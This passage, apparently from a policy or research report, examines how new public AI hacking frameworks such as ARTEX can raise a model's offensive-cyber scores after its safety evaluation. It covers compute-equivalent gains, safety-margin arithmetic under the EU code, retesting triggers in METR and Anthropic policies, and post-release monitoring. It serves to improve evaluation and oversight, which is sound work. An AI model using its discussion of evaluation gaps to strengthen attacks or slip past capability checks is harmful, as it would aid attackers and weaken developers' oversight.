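Withdrawal may have slower effects. An unmaintained tool gradually stops working with the programs it calls, as Debatty found with HexStrike. Users also have less reason to trust a copy from a stranger, and ThreatBook warns them to question the safety of any fork. New features may go only into the closed edition. However, other people can maintain the forks, and even an abandoned copy of ARTEX can improve when a better model comes out, because the user supplies the model.

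Withdrawing a tool would probably achieve more before it became popular. A developer could also give a new framework only to verified users from the start, as ThreatBook now does. That would leave far fewer copies to spread, though small organisations might lose a free way to test their own systems.

For evaluators, a withdrawn framework still counts. If *F*<sub>1</sub> is the set of free tools on the day of a test and *F*<sub>2</sub> the set at some later date, and working copies of the old tools survive, then

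$$F_1 \subseteq F_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{h \in F_1} S(M,h) \le \max_{h \in F_2} S(M,h).$$

The public baseline of a fixed model can therefore only stay the same or rise. An evaluator who drops ARTEX from a comparison because the official version is no longer available may set the baseline too low.

### Gains made after training

A developer that tested a model in June 2026 couldn't have included ARTEX in the test. If the developer hosts the model, it can retest the model and tighten the safeguards. If it has released the weights, it can warn defenders and add safeguards to its next model, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

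Whether ARTEX raised any model's score is still unknown, but researchers had measured gains of this general kind before hacking frameworks became common. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompts, tools and harnesses. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For example, if a better harness raises a model's score from 30% to 45%, and the model would have needed ten times as much training compute to reach 45% in the old harness, the gain is 10. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

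These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and the models in the studies they reviewed are several generations old. Later work has measured gains on hacking tasks directly. PentestGPT V2's additions to a bare shell and Yu and colleagues' knowledge base could each raise success rates by 20 percentage points or more.

None of these studies followed one model over time as new tools came out, which would be the most useful evidence for an evaluator. GPT-5's scores on XBOW give a rough idea of how much a new tool can change a result. GPT-5 solved at most 49% of the tasks in five older frameworks and 77% in MAPTA, which was new when the model came out, though the tests weren't closely matched. If an evaluator had also tested it in plain Codex, where it solved 67%, the gap between their best result and the MAPTA score would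 have been 10 percentage points instead of 28.

This suggests that a good first test makes later surprises smaller. The gains from new tools may also shrink as models get better at planning for themselves. A developer doesn't need a model's test result to hold forever, because an old model matters less once attackers can download a better one.

### A margin that a new framework uses up

A safety margin, which the EU code requires, can also leave room for tools that don't exist yet. With *T* again as the threshold, *S* as the evaluator's score and *g* as the most that an existing free harness could add, that room is

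$$R = T - S - g.$$

If new tools add *r* points a month, the result holds for about *R*/*r* months.

In an invented example, the threshold is 60%. A developer's model scores 42% in June, and a comparison with free harnesses suggests that using them could raise the score by at most 6 points. That leaves a margin of 12 points for gains from future tools. The developer guesses that these tools will add 2 points a month, so it expects the result to hold for six months and plans the next test for December.

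In late July, somebody publishes a new framework in which the model scores 61%, up from the previous best free result of 48%. The 13-point gain uses up the developer's 12-point margin after one month. The developer's average rate of 2 points a month might still be right over several years, but it isn't a reliable guide to how long a margin will last when the gains come in jumps.

The developer can't be sure that the model is above the threshold. On 104 tasks, a score of 61% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true rate could easily be 57%. The developer should run the framework again on fresh tasks. A developer that hosts the model can add the safeguards in the meantime and remove them later if they prove unnecessary.

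The developer of an open-weight model would have to leave enough room before the release. For the result to hold for two years at 2 points a month, it would need 48 points for future tools, so the model could score no more than 60 − 6 − 48 = 6% in the first test. This limit is probably too strict, since the gains for an ageing model should level off. But a margin alone can justify releasing the weights only when the model is far below the threshold, or when the developer has good evidence that new tools won't add much.

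A company could also express its margin in training compute, as Anthropic did with the sixfold buffer it dropped in 2024. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single new technique with a gain of just over 5 would use up most of that buffer. The buffer only had to cover techniques that Anthropic hadn't already applied in its tests. OpenAI adds safety margins in the parts of its framework on elicitation but doesn't set a fixed number.

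### When to test again

Under the EU code, companies have to update the safety report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the code, requires a full risk assessment every six months. The company can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) haven't changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to another model, or safer.

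METR's list of affordances includes tool use, so a new hacking framework should count as a change to at least one of these. A company might still argue that it doesn't, because the model is the same, but a rule that named new public tools would leave less room for that argument.

Six months is also a long time. A company that finished its assessment just before ARTEX came out would have looked again in late January 2027. If tools appear at random moments, the average wait is three months. A test that starts when something happens could come sooner, depending on what the company watches for:

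| Signal | Date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Release on GitHub | Late July | None |
| An attacker's ARTEX files visible online | Mid-August | About 3 weeks |
| First security company's report of misuse | 7 October | About 10 weeks |
| FBI alert | 13 November | About 15 weeks |
| Six-monthly assessment, at the latest | Late January | About 26 weeks |

Waiting for an official alert before retesting would have taken slightly longer than the average wait with six-monthly tests. Counting new consoles wouldn't have helped much either, since fewer than ten a week appeared in August. Testing every new framework on release would be fastest, but most will never matter. A company could try the promising ones on a small set of tasks and start a full test only when one clearly beats the company's own harness. The small test would need several runs, because a single run on 40 tasks can easily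 miss a difference of 10 points.

In METR's example, most of the triggers for lighter tests are actions by the developer, such as doubling the model's effective compute (a measure that also credits better algorithms), finishing a round of training after the main one, or giving the model new tools. A new framework released by someone outside the company triggers none of these. The trigger for a full assessment is broader and includes material changes to the assumptions behind the decision that a risk is acceptable. If a company had assumed that no free tool could beat its harness by more than 6 points, the framework in the invented example would clearly trigger a full assessment.

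Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated. The current version has no rule about a test's harness, so a new framework alone probably wouldn't require a new test.

The EU code also requires companies to monitor their models after release. For a hosted model, a company can search its traffic for a framework's standard instructions and see what users achieve with the framework. Once people run the model on their own computers, the company can't do this and has to rely on outside evidence, such as exposed consoles. For example, Poireault reports that Censys's scan found software for sharing or reselling access to AI models on 43 of the ARTEX machines. Attackers' choice of model and budget may therefore change quickly.

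Official lists of tools to watch differ. The Hacker News notes that CISA's list of five tools includes HexStrike, while recent Italian and Swiss warnings mention a harness from DeepSeek instead. Operators also seem to use more than one framework, since 70 machines ran both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. When a new tool appears, the evaluator should therefore check which tasks it solves that the older ones can't, even if its total score is no higher.
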